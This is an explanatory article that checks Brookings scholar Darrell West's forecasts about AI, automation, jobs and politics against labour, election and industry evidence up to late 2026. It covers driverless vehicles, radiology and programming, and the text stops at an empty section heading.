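# Darrell West's forecasts on AI, jobs and elections, checked against events

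## Who Darrell West is and how his forecasts can be checked

Darrell M. West is an American political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, D.C. He has written more than two dozen books, many of them on elections, the news media and technology policy. From 2015 on he wrote repeatedly about how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would affect jobs, and from 2023 about how AI would affect elections. He writes for officials and the general public, and usually presents forecasts and policy advice together. By December 2026 the oldest of these forecasts were eleven years old, and enough time had passed to compare many of them with events.

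### From campaign advertising to AI

West earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981 and taught political science at Brown University from 1982 to 2008. According to his *Curriculum Vita* (2017), he ran Brown's public opinion laboratory for twenty years and directed its Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000. Much of his early research was about campaigns. *Air Wars*, his study of television advertising in elections, came out in 1993 and reached a seventh edition in 2017.

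In 2008 he moved to Brookings as vice president and director of Governance Studies, its programme on political institutions. When Brookings announced the appointment, its president, Strobe Talbott, talked about polarisation, troubled electoral systems and reform of Congress. In 2010 West also became founding director of the Center for Technology Innovation, and most of his writing on AI dates from after that. His Brookings staff profile, *Darrell M. West*, now lists the vice-presidency under past positions and his present post as senior fellow in the technology center. It doesn't date the change, but he was still vice president in July 2020 and was introducing himself as a senior fellow by September 2024.

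West's career has some bearing on how much weight his forecasts deserve. He has done his own research on campaigns and political advertising for decades, but he mostly relies on engineers and economists for findings about what machines can do and how many workers they might replace, and then draws political conclusions from those findings.

### What he wrote

The forecasts come mainly from five works:

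- October 2015: *What happens if robots take the jobs?*, a Brookings paper. West asks how people outside the workforce would get health care and pensions if machines left society needing fewer workers.
- May 2018: *The Future of Work*. West takes the same question to book length and adds chapters on a new social contract, lifetime learning and whether politics is up to the task. (Brookings' catalogue has a release date of October 2019, but West was already selling copies at the launch on 14 May 2018, which Brookings (2018) transcribed.)
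- July 2020: *Turning Point*, with John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. They go through the uses of AI sector by sector and propose rules for getting the benefits while limiting the harm.
- 2023: *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*, a short essay on what generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request) would do to campaigning. One of its subjects is microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups of voters chosen from personal data. The essay is undated, but West cites a poll from April 2023 in it.
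- September 2024: *Lies That Kill*, with his Brookings colleague Elaine Kamarck. It is a guide for citizens to disinformation, meaning false information that people spread on purpose, with or without AI. At the launch, which Brookings transcribed as *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), Kamarck said they had written it for citizens and not for experts in algorithms.

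Most of the 2018 argument is already in the 2015 paper. West opens the 2015 paper with a story about his assistant, Hillary, who was rescheduling an appointment by email with someone called Amy. Hillary noticed that Amy was a program only after Amy sent several more emails over a weekend without getting an answer.

West argues that as machines and software take over work, firms can produce as much as before, or more, with fewer people. Americans get much of their health insurance and retirement saving through full-time jobs, so people who lose those jobs also lose the benefits. In his view, a permanent underclass may form if government does not find another way to provide them. His remedies include a basic income, a larger earned income tax credit (a tax refund for low-paid workers), accounts that pay for retraining throughout life, and benefit credits for volunteers.

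West also cites doubters, including the economists David Autor and Richard Freeman, who did not think computers explained the weak job growth of the time, and Robert Gordon, who ranked recent computing below electrification and cars. He makes the rest of his argument conditional on society needing fewer workers.

### Utopia, dystopia and the policy that decides

In the 2015 paper, West also illustrated the good outcome with Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, whose hero falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that people stop working at 45 and live well. He opened his April 2018 essay, *Will robots and AI take your job?*, with the same story.

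West thought the effect of AI on work would depend on how well the transition was handled. "If this transition is handled well, it could usher in a utopian period", he writes in *Artificial intelligence will disrupt the future of work. Are we ready?*, Brookings' summary of his 2018 book. Poor decisions, he adds, could produce dystopias that are "chaotic, violent, and authoritarian in nature". Brookings' *Will the future of work be a utopia or a dystopia?* reports that at the book's launch he described one path to a more inclusive society with more leisure and culture, and another to high unemployment, inequality and no guaranteed benefits. *When the Robots Come*, the Richmond Fed's review, quotes the book's warning that "unless we get serious about impending economic transformations" the country may end up with widespread inequality and social conflict.

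*Turning Point* uses the same frame, and its title refers to it. In an interview about the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, West told Andy Fitch that AI could move society towards either utopia or dystopia and that public policy was "the most crucial variable" in determining which.

In 2018 West used "policy" to mean mainly support for workers, through portable benefits, paid family leave, a basic income and retraining. In 2020 he and Allen asked mostly for oversight of the technology, including independent audits for bias, tighter privacy rules, advisory boards at federal agencies and penalties for malicious use. Help for the workforce was one item among many. Pedro Robles and Daniel Mallinson, reviewing the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, thought the recommendations were specific but limited in depth, and pointed out that West and Allen call for a balance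 between innovation and regulation without prescribing how to strike it. Both the 2018 and 2020 lists were long, and neither set a standard for judging whether a government had met West's condition.

Many of West's claims are therefore conditional forecasts, predictions that something will happen if a stated condition holds. Such forecasts are legitimate, but his are very hard to prove wrong. If policy and the result are both good, or both bad, the outcome fits his forecast. Only a good result without the reforms, or a bad one despite them, could count against him. Even then, because he never specified in advance what handling the transition well would consist of, a defender could always reply that the reforms were better or worse than they looked. A middling result between utopia and dystopia, which is what most technologies have produced, doesn't clearly count either way.

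West was trying to change what governments did, so his forecast did not fail if a harm he warned of was avoided because governments acted. But he offered a choice between two futures, and in 2018 he assumed without qualification that a large disruption of work was coming whatever governments decided. That assumption is the part of his argument that events can most easily contradict.

### How the claims are scored

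West can be held more firmly to what he wrote in a book than to what he said in a podcast, because a book is drafted and edited. In a Reddit question session about *Turning Point*, he said he did not think jobs would run out for the whole population and that technology was more likely to help people do their work. That is much milder than the heading in Brookings' summary of the 2018 book, "There will be fewer jobs in the future."

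Podcast transcripts can also credit a statement to the wrong speaker. The transcript of Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), a podcast with West and Allen, who wrote *Turning Point* together, attributes to Allen the statement that policy is "the crucial factor". But the same answer includes a remark about not worrying over robots that enslave humanity, and West said almost the same thing on Reddit, so the transcriber may have mixed up the two men. It is safer to hold West to what he told Fitch.

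Checking West's forecasts also requires separating his own numbers from those he borrowed. His writing on jobs cites many automation estimates, which are studies' figures for the share of jobs or tasks that machines could take over. An automation estimate is not a forecast of unemployment or a measure of displacement, the loss of a worker's job because a machine or program now does the work, since a firm may be able to automate a task and never do so. A related measure, AI exposure, is how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with, and an exposed worker may simply get more done. West also borrowed a projection about men out of work from Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary. Economists usually follow that trend through prime-age men, those aged 25 to 54.

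If a figure West borrowed turns out wrong, the error belongs first to the person who produced it, but West is responsible for choosing it and for what he built on it. In the 2015 paper, for example, he reports the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of 15.6 million new jobs between 2012 and 2022, then adds his own judgment that the bureau had probably underestimated the disruption from new technology.

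The verb also affects how to judge a forecast. If West wrote that something "will" happen and it didn't, he was wrong. "Could" commits him to less, so he deserves credit if the event happened, but if it didn't, he at most raised a possibility that did not materialise. He sometimes blurs the two with phrases like "likely could".

West seldom gives dates for his own predictions. On Reddit he agreed that it would be "a long time" before anyone had general AI, able to do well across a large variety of tasks. Six years later, a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. One could argue that general AI came sooner than he expected, or that he meant something more capable, but he named no year or test that would settle the question. In the same session he said that "perfect deepfakes", AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that show real people saying or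 doing things they did not, were very close. "Very close" implies a few years at most, which is specific enough to compare with the 2024 campaign.

A forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. West opened the launch of *Lies That Kill* with Pizzagate, the 2016 rumour about a child-abuse ring that led a man to take a gun to a Washington pizzeria. People built and spread that story without generative AI. A later election full of false stories would therefore not confirm a forecast about AI without evidence that AI had helped create or spread them. Forecasts about jobs and politics have the same problem, so each step in the reasoning needs its own check before the forecaster gets any credit for the conclusion.

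The verdicts are these:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened much as West described it, within the time he gave or plainly implied |
| Borne out late | It happened, but after that time |
| Not borne out | The time passed without it, or the opposite happened |
| Still open | The claim is clear enough to fail, but its date or its condition has not arrived |
| Too vague to score | No observation that people could agree on would count as failure |

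West's sentence about a transition that is "handled well" is too vague to score. The wording is his own, so he alone is responsible for it. It says only what "could" happen and gives no date. For the reasons above, there is no test for whether the transition was handled well. The sentence also sets no threshold for the good results (peace, prosperity and leisure) or the bad ones (chaos and violence). Readers can therefore take it as a warning that came true or a promise kept, depending on whether they think the years since 2018 have gone badly or well.

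A similar sentence in the April 2018 essay can be tested. West wrote that if the employment impact reached 38 percent, Western democracies "likely could resort to authoritarianism". This claim also has no date, but it gives a number and a recognisable result, so it could be proved wrong if a country lost that share of its jobs and stayed democratic. No Western democracy had lost anything near that share to machines by December 2026, so the verdict is still open. The 38 percent matches the plain average of five percentages he had just listed from other people's studies (54, 47, 45, 30 and 14). The average is West's own, since it combines shares of jobs with shares of work activities, and none of the studies forecast it.

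## How many jobs would go, and what that would do to politics

In his April 2018 essay and at the launch of *The Future of Work* a month later, West argued that machines could take over a large share of work. If they did, he said, many people would lose their jobs or the benefits attached to them, and their anger would feed populism or something worse. American politics has since been about as turbulent as he expected, but by December 2026 the job losses he thought would cause the turbulence had not happened.

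### The 38 percent mean

West built the essay on five automation estimates. One came from Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, one from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford University, two from the consultancy McKinsey, and one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. West reported them like this:

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel, 2014 | 54% | EU jobs at risk of computerisation | None given |
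| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% | US workers whose jobs have a high probability of automation | 20 years |
| McKinsey, reported in 2016 | 45% | Paid activities that existing technology could do | None given |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 30% | Work activities that machines could take over | By 2030 |
| OECD | 14% | Jobs in 32 countries that are highly automatable | None given |

The 38 percent in West's warning about authoritarianism is the average of 54, 47, 45, 30 and 14 percent. This average mixes shares of jobs with shares of work activities, so it is hard to say what it is 38 percent of. If software took over 45 percent of the activities in every job, employers might cut nearly half their staff, or they might keep everyone and give them different work.

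The five figures also cover different periods, and none accounts for new jobs or for people who find other work, as a forecast of net unemployment would. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. McKinsey's 30 percent was the top of a range that began near zero, with a midpoint of 15 percent.

The five estimates are not independent either. For Bruegel, Jeremy Bowles applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities for American occupations to European employment data, so West's average counts the Oxford method, and any mistakes in it, twice. Without Bruegel, the mean is 34 percent. West also left out a further 32 percent of jobs that the OECD researchers thought faced a significant risk. If he had included them, the mean of all five estimates would have been 44 percent.

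His OECD footnote is wrong too. It cites a 2016 paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who covered 21 countries and put the share of automatable jobs at 9 percent. The 14 percent and the 32 countries come from a 2018 OECD paper by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. Using the lower figure would change the average only slightly, to 37 percent.

West also cited a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of 1,896 experts, 48 percent of whom expected machines to have displaced large numbers of workers by 2025. The other 52 percent expected that technology would not have destroyed more jobs than it created by then, and they appear to have been right about the United States.

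### Young black men and prime-age men

At the book launch, West applied the lowest of the five estimates, the OECD's 14 percent, to young black men. He put their unemployment rate at 33 percent, said one could "just add" the 14 percent, and concluded that the rate was likely to reach 50 percent, rounding up from 47.

The addition is a mistake in any case. The unemployment rate is the share of people without work among those who either have a job or are looking for one, and only the 67 percent who have jobs can lose them. If 14 percent of the young black men in work lost their jobs, kept looking and found nothing, the rate would rise by 9.4 points (0.14 × 67), to about 42 percent. About a quarter of them would have to lose their jobs for the rate to reach 50 percent. That could happen, since the OECD researchers expected low-skilled workers to suffer most, but West used the average for all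 workers and didn't argue for a higher figure.

West gave no age range, and the official monthly release has no separate unemployment rate for young black men. The closest figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) are the October 2026 rates of 23.3 percent for black teenagers of both sexes and 5.3 percent for black men aged 20 and over. The teenage rate is erratic because the group is small. It was 17.1 percent in January and 26.8 percent in June, according to the *Unemployment Rate* series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

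A rate above 50 percent wouldn't have been new, either. Unemployment among black men aged 16 to 19 peaked at 57.2 percent in June 2013, during the slow recovery from the Great Recession, according to *Unemployment Data*, a page by the jobs advocacy group NJFAC that uses official statistics. West's forecast is still open because no technology has yet removed 14 percent of jobs, but his arithmetic would be wrong even if one did.

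West also cited Lawrence Summers's prediction that a third of prime-age men would not be working by 2050. He said this might sound far-fetched but that 12 percent were already outside the workforce, up from 2 percent in 1948. The two measures differ slightly, because a man who is looking for a job isn't working but counts as part of the workforce.

By West's figures, the share of prime-age men in the workforce fell by 10 points in 70 years. For Summers's projection that a third of them will be outside it by 2050 to come true, the share would have to fall another 21 points in 32 years, between four and five times as fast. The projection has 24 years left to run, but there is no sign yet of that faster decline. The share was 89.4 percent in June 2025, according to FRED Trends' *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, slightly above the 88 percent that West gave in 2018.

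### Jobs by late 2026

Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). It fell partly because people had left the labour force, which was a million smaller than a year earlier. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, while analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs.

The unemployment rate misses people who have stopped looking for work, the group West worried about most. But if machines were driving workers out of the labor force for good, participation should be falling among people of prime working age, 25 to 54. Their participation rate was 83.7 percent in September 2026, up from about 82 percent in 2018, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate*. West's launch slides gave white unemployment as 3.7 percent in May 2018, and it was 3.7 percent again in October 2026.

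Total employment rose from about 155 million in spring 2018 to 163.6 million in October 2026. A heading in Brookings' summary of the book said there would be fewer jobs in the future. That has not happened so far, though the forecast had no date. The Richmond Fed's reviewer had doubted this part of the argument from the start, complaining that West mentioned but did not explore what robots would free people to do. The reviewer added that past innovation had destroyed jobs but had also brought wage growth and kinds of work that nobody had imagined.

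The best-known count of layoffs due to AI comes from the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, who found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly 0.13 percent of the number of Americans at work in October. A 14 percent loss would be about 23 million jobs, and a 38 percent loss about 62 million.

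The count could be too low, because Dong and Briggs include only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. They leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. Goldman's own model estimated a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The count could also be too high. A Brookings review of research on AI and work points out that chief executives would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic. But the undercount would have to be enormous for the true total to be anywhere near West's lowest estimate.

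AI layoffs were not rising steadily either. Lichtenberg notes that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, the rush to build data centres had raised related construction employment an estimated 319,000 jobs above trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

Goldman still expects much larger losses. According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Briggs estimates that AI could displace about 9 percent of workers and finds that companies have historically waited for recessions to make automation layoffs. If he is right, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen in the next downturn, when employers will also have far more capable AI than West was writing about in 2018. Briggs's estimate is still lower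 than all five that West used.

### The dispute over young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns early-career workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow employment at the same firms over time, comparing age groups within occupations grouped by AI exposure. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put the employment shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations at about 19 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

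Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and got a different answer. Unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research extended the comparison into 2026. They report that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

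Both findings can be true. Most workers in exposed occupations are not in their early twenties, so an average for all ages can hide a sharp fall among the young. The household survey is also too small to measure narrow age groups reliably, and it assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

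It is harder to tell how much of the fall is due to AI. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Morgan Frank and colleagues reached a similar result. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later controlled for other influences, the drop in entry-level employment became noticeable only in 2024. That weakens the link they originally drew to ChatGPT's launch but makes an AI effect more believable, since by 2024 the models were much better and many more firms were using them.

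Evidence from employers suggests that AI has had a small effect on jobs overall. SIEPR's economists cite census data in which only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment at all, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their firms, researchers found changes in tasks but none yet in employment, hours or pay.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get hired since about 2024, but it probably hasn't changed national employment much. Older workers may suffer more once they lose a job. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that Goldman found workers aged 35 and over were hurt most after AI layoffs.

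### The political forecasts

West thought that if 38 percent of jobs disappeared, the United States would look like Syria or Iraq, with bands of armed young men who had no prospects. But he thought even a small rise in unemployment would have severe political effects. He cited the Great Recession, when 10 percent unemployment gave rise to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and eventually helped to make Donald Trump president.

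At the launch, West said people were also angry because big companies no longer needed many employees. In 1962 AT&T was worth about $20 billion in today's money and employed 564,000 people. Apple in 2017 was worth 40 times as much and employed 116,000. More people were left with temporary or part-time work and no benefits, and West thought this and automation together were producing populist politicians.

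West's best-known forecast from the launch was that "Trumpism is going to outlast Trump". Taken literally, it is still open, because Trump is president again and his term runs to January 2029. West also said that Trumpism was not an aberration, and events have borne that out. Trump lost in 2020, kept his hold on the Republican Party and won in 2024. West deserves credit for this, because in 2018 many people still treated Trump's first victory as a fluke.

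West wrote that control of government "could gyrate" between very conservative and very liberal leaders. Democrats took the House of Representatives in 2018 and the White House and Senate in 2020. Republicans won back the House in 2022 and the White House and Senate in 2024, and in November 2026 Democrats swept the midterms, as *Fortune* put it. Control had often changed hands before 2018 too, and presidents' parties usually lose seats in midterms. But 2016, 2020 and 2024 were the first three presidential elections in a row to change the party in the White House since the 1890s. The forecast was right about the swings but less accurate about the leaders, since Joe Biden had won his party's nomination as one of its moderates.

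West also warned that every presidential election "may" turn out like 2016, when Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote. He thought this could happen because prosperity was concentrated in a few places while the Electoral College gave extra weight to the rest. Neither later election produced a split. Biden won the popular vote in 2020 by about 7 million votes and the Electoral College by 306 to 232. Trump won both in 2024, by about 1.5 percentage points and by 312 to 226. The 2020 election came close to a split, however. If about 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had gone the other way, the Electoral College would have tied and the House would have chosen the president.

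West never said what would count as "Trumpism on steroids", so it is too vague to score. At the launch he described it as something the country could still avoid by managing change carefully, but in the essay he wrote that the political system was likely to move towards it. His forecast that politics would be "chaotic and turbulent" for decades was clearer, and it has held for its first eight years. A mob attacked the Capitol in January 2021 to stop Congress from certifying Biden's victory, and a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in 2024. But this was an easy forecast to make, and West himself called it "safe to predict".

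### Populism without the job losses

Populism came back before the mass job losses that were supposed to strengthen it. When Trump won in November 2024, unemployment was just over 4 percent. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI, but its count runs until almost two years after the election. The number by election day was therefore lower, and too small to explain the result.

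The one episode of mass unemployment since 2018 did not fit West's argument that job losses fuel populism. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed the US unemployment rate to nearly 15 percent, well above the 10 percent that West blamed for the Tea Party, and that November voters voted out President Trump, a populist. The pandemic is an imperfect test because people knew that a virus had caused the job losses and the government sent them money. Still, it suggests that unemployment may hurt whoever is in office, populist or not.

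West's argument holds up better for the earlier wave of automation in factories. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, in *Political Machinery* (2018), compared local labour markets across the United States and found more support for Trump in 2016 where industry had adopted more robots, after allowing for trade and other explanations. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. The calculation depends on everything else staying the same, and the vote in those states was close enough that many other things could also have changed the result.

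Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found similar evidence in Europe. Their 2021 paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose backgrounds made them more likely to work in jobs exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

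These studies support West's claim that modest job losses can have large political effects, at least when the losses are concentrated in particular places. They are not evidence that AI had such an effect in 2024. Future job losses from AI may also affect politics differently, because the jobs most exposed to AI are less geographically concentrated than factory jobs were. The Brookings review notes that office and administrative work, for example, is spread fairly evenly across the country, so people who lose those jobs may find others nearby. If so, AI could displace many workers without creating as many of the left-behind towns that West expected to produce the political effects.

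## Which occupations would change, and how soon

West and Allen organised *Turning Point* by sector, with chapters on health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and national defence. West made most of his claims about particular occupations in interviews and at events around the book. He was right about where driverless vehicles would first appear. Radiologists, the profession he most often called threatened, were still in short supply five years later. (The idea of war fought at machine speed was Allen's, so it doesn't count for or against West.)

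Reviewers of the book paid little attention to its forecasts about workers. The Cato Institute's reviewer found it well researched but thought West and Allen had neglected the economic power of technology companies. The reviewer also asked whether the ethical safeguards they proposed would be more than advisory. Robles and Mallinson wanted more on criminal justice, including software that helps lawyers with research and judges with sentencing. West later named law as a profession that AI would change, but the book has no chapter on law or programming.

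### Drivers

At the launch of *The Future of Work* in May 2018, West said Uber had ordered 24,000 driverless cars for delivery from the following year. But Volvo Cars had announced only a framework agreement, which DW described as non-binding, to sell Uber "tens of thousands" of base vehicles between 2019 and 2021. A Volvo spokesman gave 24,000 as the maximum, according to Fortune (2017), and Uber was still developing the system that would drive the cars. An Uber executive told Fortune that the company might buy more or fewer, depending on the technology and regulations.

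Uber's plan was already in trouble when West spoke. Two months earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber had suspended its road tests. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving division to a start-up called Aurora, having never put a driverless fleet into service. West had presented an optional purchase as a firm order, and the deliveries did not happen as he described.

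By August 2020, West was more cautious. At a Brookings Institution online event, transcribed as *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*, he said the shift to driverless vehicles had slowed. He did not expect consumers to have driverless cars within the next few years. He expected ride-hailing, taxis and trucks to come first, and thought long-distance trucking suited the technology especially well.

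This was a good forecast. In the next few years, no carmaker sold private buyers a car that could do without a driver, while robotaxis became a real business. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and averaged more than half a million paid rides a week. Stumpf counts 15 cities where Waymo was operating, and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) counts 14. West had named Uber and Lyft as the interested companies, and both sold their self-driving divisions within a year.

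In a CNN (2025) interview on 9 November, West said taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be at risk "probably a little bit more down the road". Waymo's 4,000 cars provide half a million rides a week, or about 18 per car per day, which is perhaps the work of one or two drivers. On that rough estimate, Waymo could have replaced several thousand full-time drivers at most, and fewer if some of its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

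The effect is uneven, because most of those rides are in California. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using the state regulator's data, that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Drivers in San Francisco or Los Angeles may therefore face competition that would not show up in national figures. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which at the same rate of use would mean 2.5 million rides a week. But its cars drove nearly half their California miles in the third quarter without a passenger. Waymo also still needs people to clean and charge the cars and to provide remote help, which Hubbard estimates is needed about four times per hundred rides.

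West thought public fear would be a serious obstacle. In the July 2020 podcast that Brookings transcribed, he cited a survey in which only about 21 percent of Americans were willing to ride in a driverless vehicle. He considered the fear misplaced because human error played a part in 90 percent of accidents and software doesn't get drunk or distracted. That argument leaves out the new mistakes software might make. Fear has not stopped the service from growing to half a million rides a week, though it could reach that number even if most Americans still refused to ride.

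Driverless trucks have taken longer. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and sees only "signs of life" now. By June 2026, the autonomous vehicles of Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division, had driven 440,000 miles, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. The United States has around two million heavy-truck drivers. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on its results by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

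Production of Aurora-equipped trucks is increasing. The engineering firm Roush aimed to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The freight carrier Hirschbach plans to add 500 in 2027 and 2028, though CFi.CN describes that agreement as a memorandum of understanding, so it may prove as flexible as Uber's deal with Volvo. Aurora wants carriers to buy the trucks themselves and pay it 85 cents a mile or more for the automated driver, which would have them choosing directly between that fee and a human driver's wage.

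The Cato Institute's reviewer says West and Allen saw conflicting state laws as the major challenge to wide use of driverless vehicles in the United States. State rules did matter in California, which issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). But Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and Aurora did not begin driverless deliveries there until 2025. The technology seems to have caused more delay than the law. West correctly predicted the order in which markets would adopt driverless vehicles, but the risk to drivers' jobs is still uncertain.

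### Radiologists

In the July 2020 podcast, West said that AI could read CAT scans and X-rays accurately and that radiologists were therefore "an occupation that is going to be at risk". He also said that ethicists would be in demand. He used radiologists as an example again on CNN in 2025, saying that people would expect them to be immune from AI but that they were not.

Radiologists were in high demand in 2025. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in the magazine *Works in Progress*, that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year. Vacancy rates were the highest ever, and average pay was about $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Inflation accounts for most of that increase, but pay still rose faster than prices, whereas in a declining occupation both real pay and vacancies would be expected to fall.

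West was right that AI could read scans, but it did not follow that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening helps to explain why. Software scored each mammogram for risk, but radiologists still read every scan, with one reading each low-risk scan and two reading each high-risk scan. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers and colleagues report results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

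Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44 percent cut in readings, enough that a service that only did screening might eventually hire fewer people. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, and radiologists also read other kinds of scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Much of the cut came from dropping a second reading that is standard in Europe but that most American hospitals don't do. Doctors may also order more scans if reading them becomes cheaper and faster.

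Judging by the Cato Institute's summary, *Turning Point* came closer to this result than West did in interviews. In the health chapter, he and Allen list breast cancer detection among the ways AI could help physicians with diagnosis. Molly Kinder of New America, a Washington research organisation, had also come closer than West at his 2018 book launch, when she said radiologists would have to learn to work with the technology.

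West's claim that radiologists are "at risk" is too vague to score, since he never said how many would lose their jobs or by when. AI may yet read scans without a radiologist, and the systems of 2026 are much more capable than those he described in 2020. But in 2025 he still used radiologists as an example in an answer about jobs already being lost, when the evidence on employment suggested that radiology was not losing jobs.

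### Programmers and lawyers

On CNN, West recalled that five or ten years earlier people had been told to learn to code because it was a safe career. He said that technology companies had since announced many layoffs, and that several had cited AI as the reason and reported that a third or more of the people they let go were software engineers.

The proportion of engineers among laid-off workers is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs. If engineers make up a third of a company's staff, about a third of the people laid off in any random round will be engineers, whatever the cause. Companies' own explanations aren't much better evidence, since AI is a convenient reason to give.

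Employment figures support a narrower version of his claim. Andrew Van Dam reported in the *Washington Post* in March 2025 that the number of Americans working as computer programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of software developers had barely changed. In the official classification, programmers mainly write and test code, while developers, a much larger group, also decide what to build and design it. Some of the fall may come from employers changing job titles. But a fall would be expected if AI took over routine coding first, as would the drop in employment among young workers in exposed occupations.

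*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (*Business Standard*, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 percent in undergraduate programmes and 27 percent in graduate programmes. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so visa policy may explain part of their larger fall. Enrolment also reflects students' expectations about jobs, which could be wrong. If demand for engineers recovers, the students who stayed may face less competition.

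West's claim that coding was no longer a safe choice has proved correct for people starting their careers. It is not yet clear that AI has displaced large numbers of experienced engineers. A sharp change after 2026 would not be surprising, since AI can now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

West was more tentative about lawyers. When the CNN presenter asked whether AI would "decimate" entry-level work at law firms, he answered that some professions would certainly change. He said lawyers spend much of their time looking for relevant past cases, and that AI was "really good" at that. It has not always been reliable, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Models have improved a great deal since then, but lawyers are still responsible for the briefs they sign, so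 someone has to check the AI's work.

As with radiology, West described a task that AI could do but did not say how much of the job would remain. A firm might hire fewer juniors to do research, or cheaper research might let it take on clients who could not afford its services before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected lawyers' employment to grow by 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, though that is a projection, not evidence of what happened. West said only that there would be "a change", which is too vague to score.

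### From entry-level work to the professions

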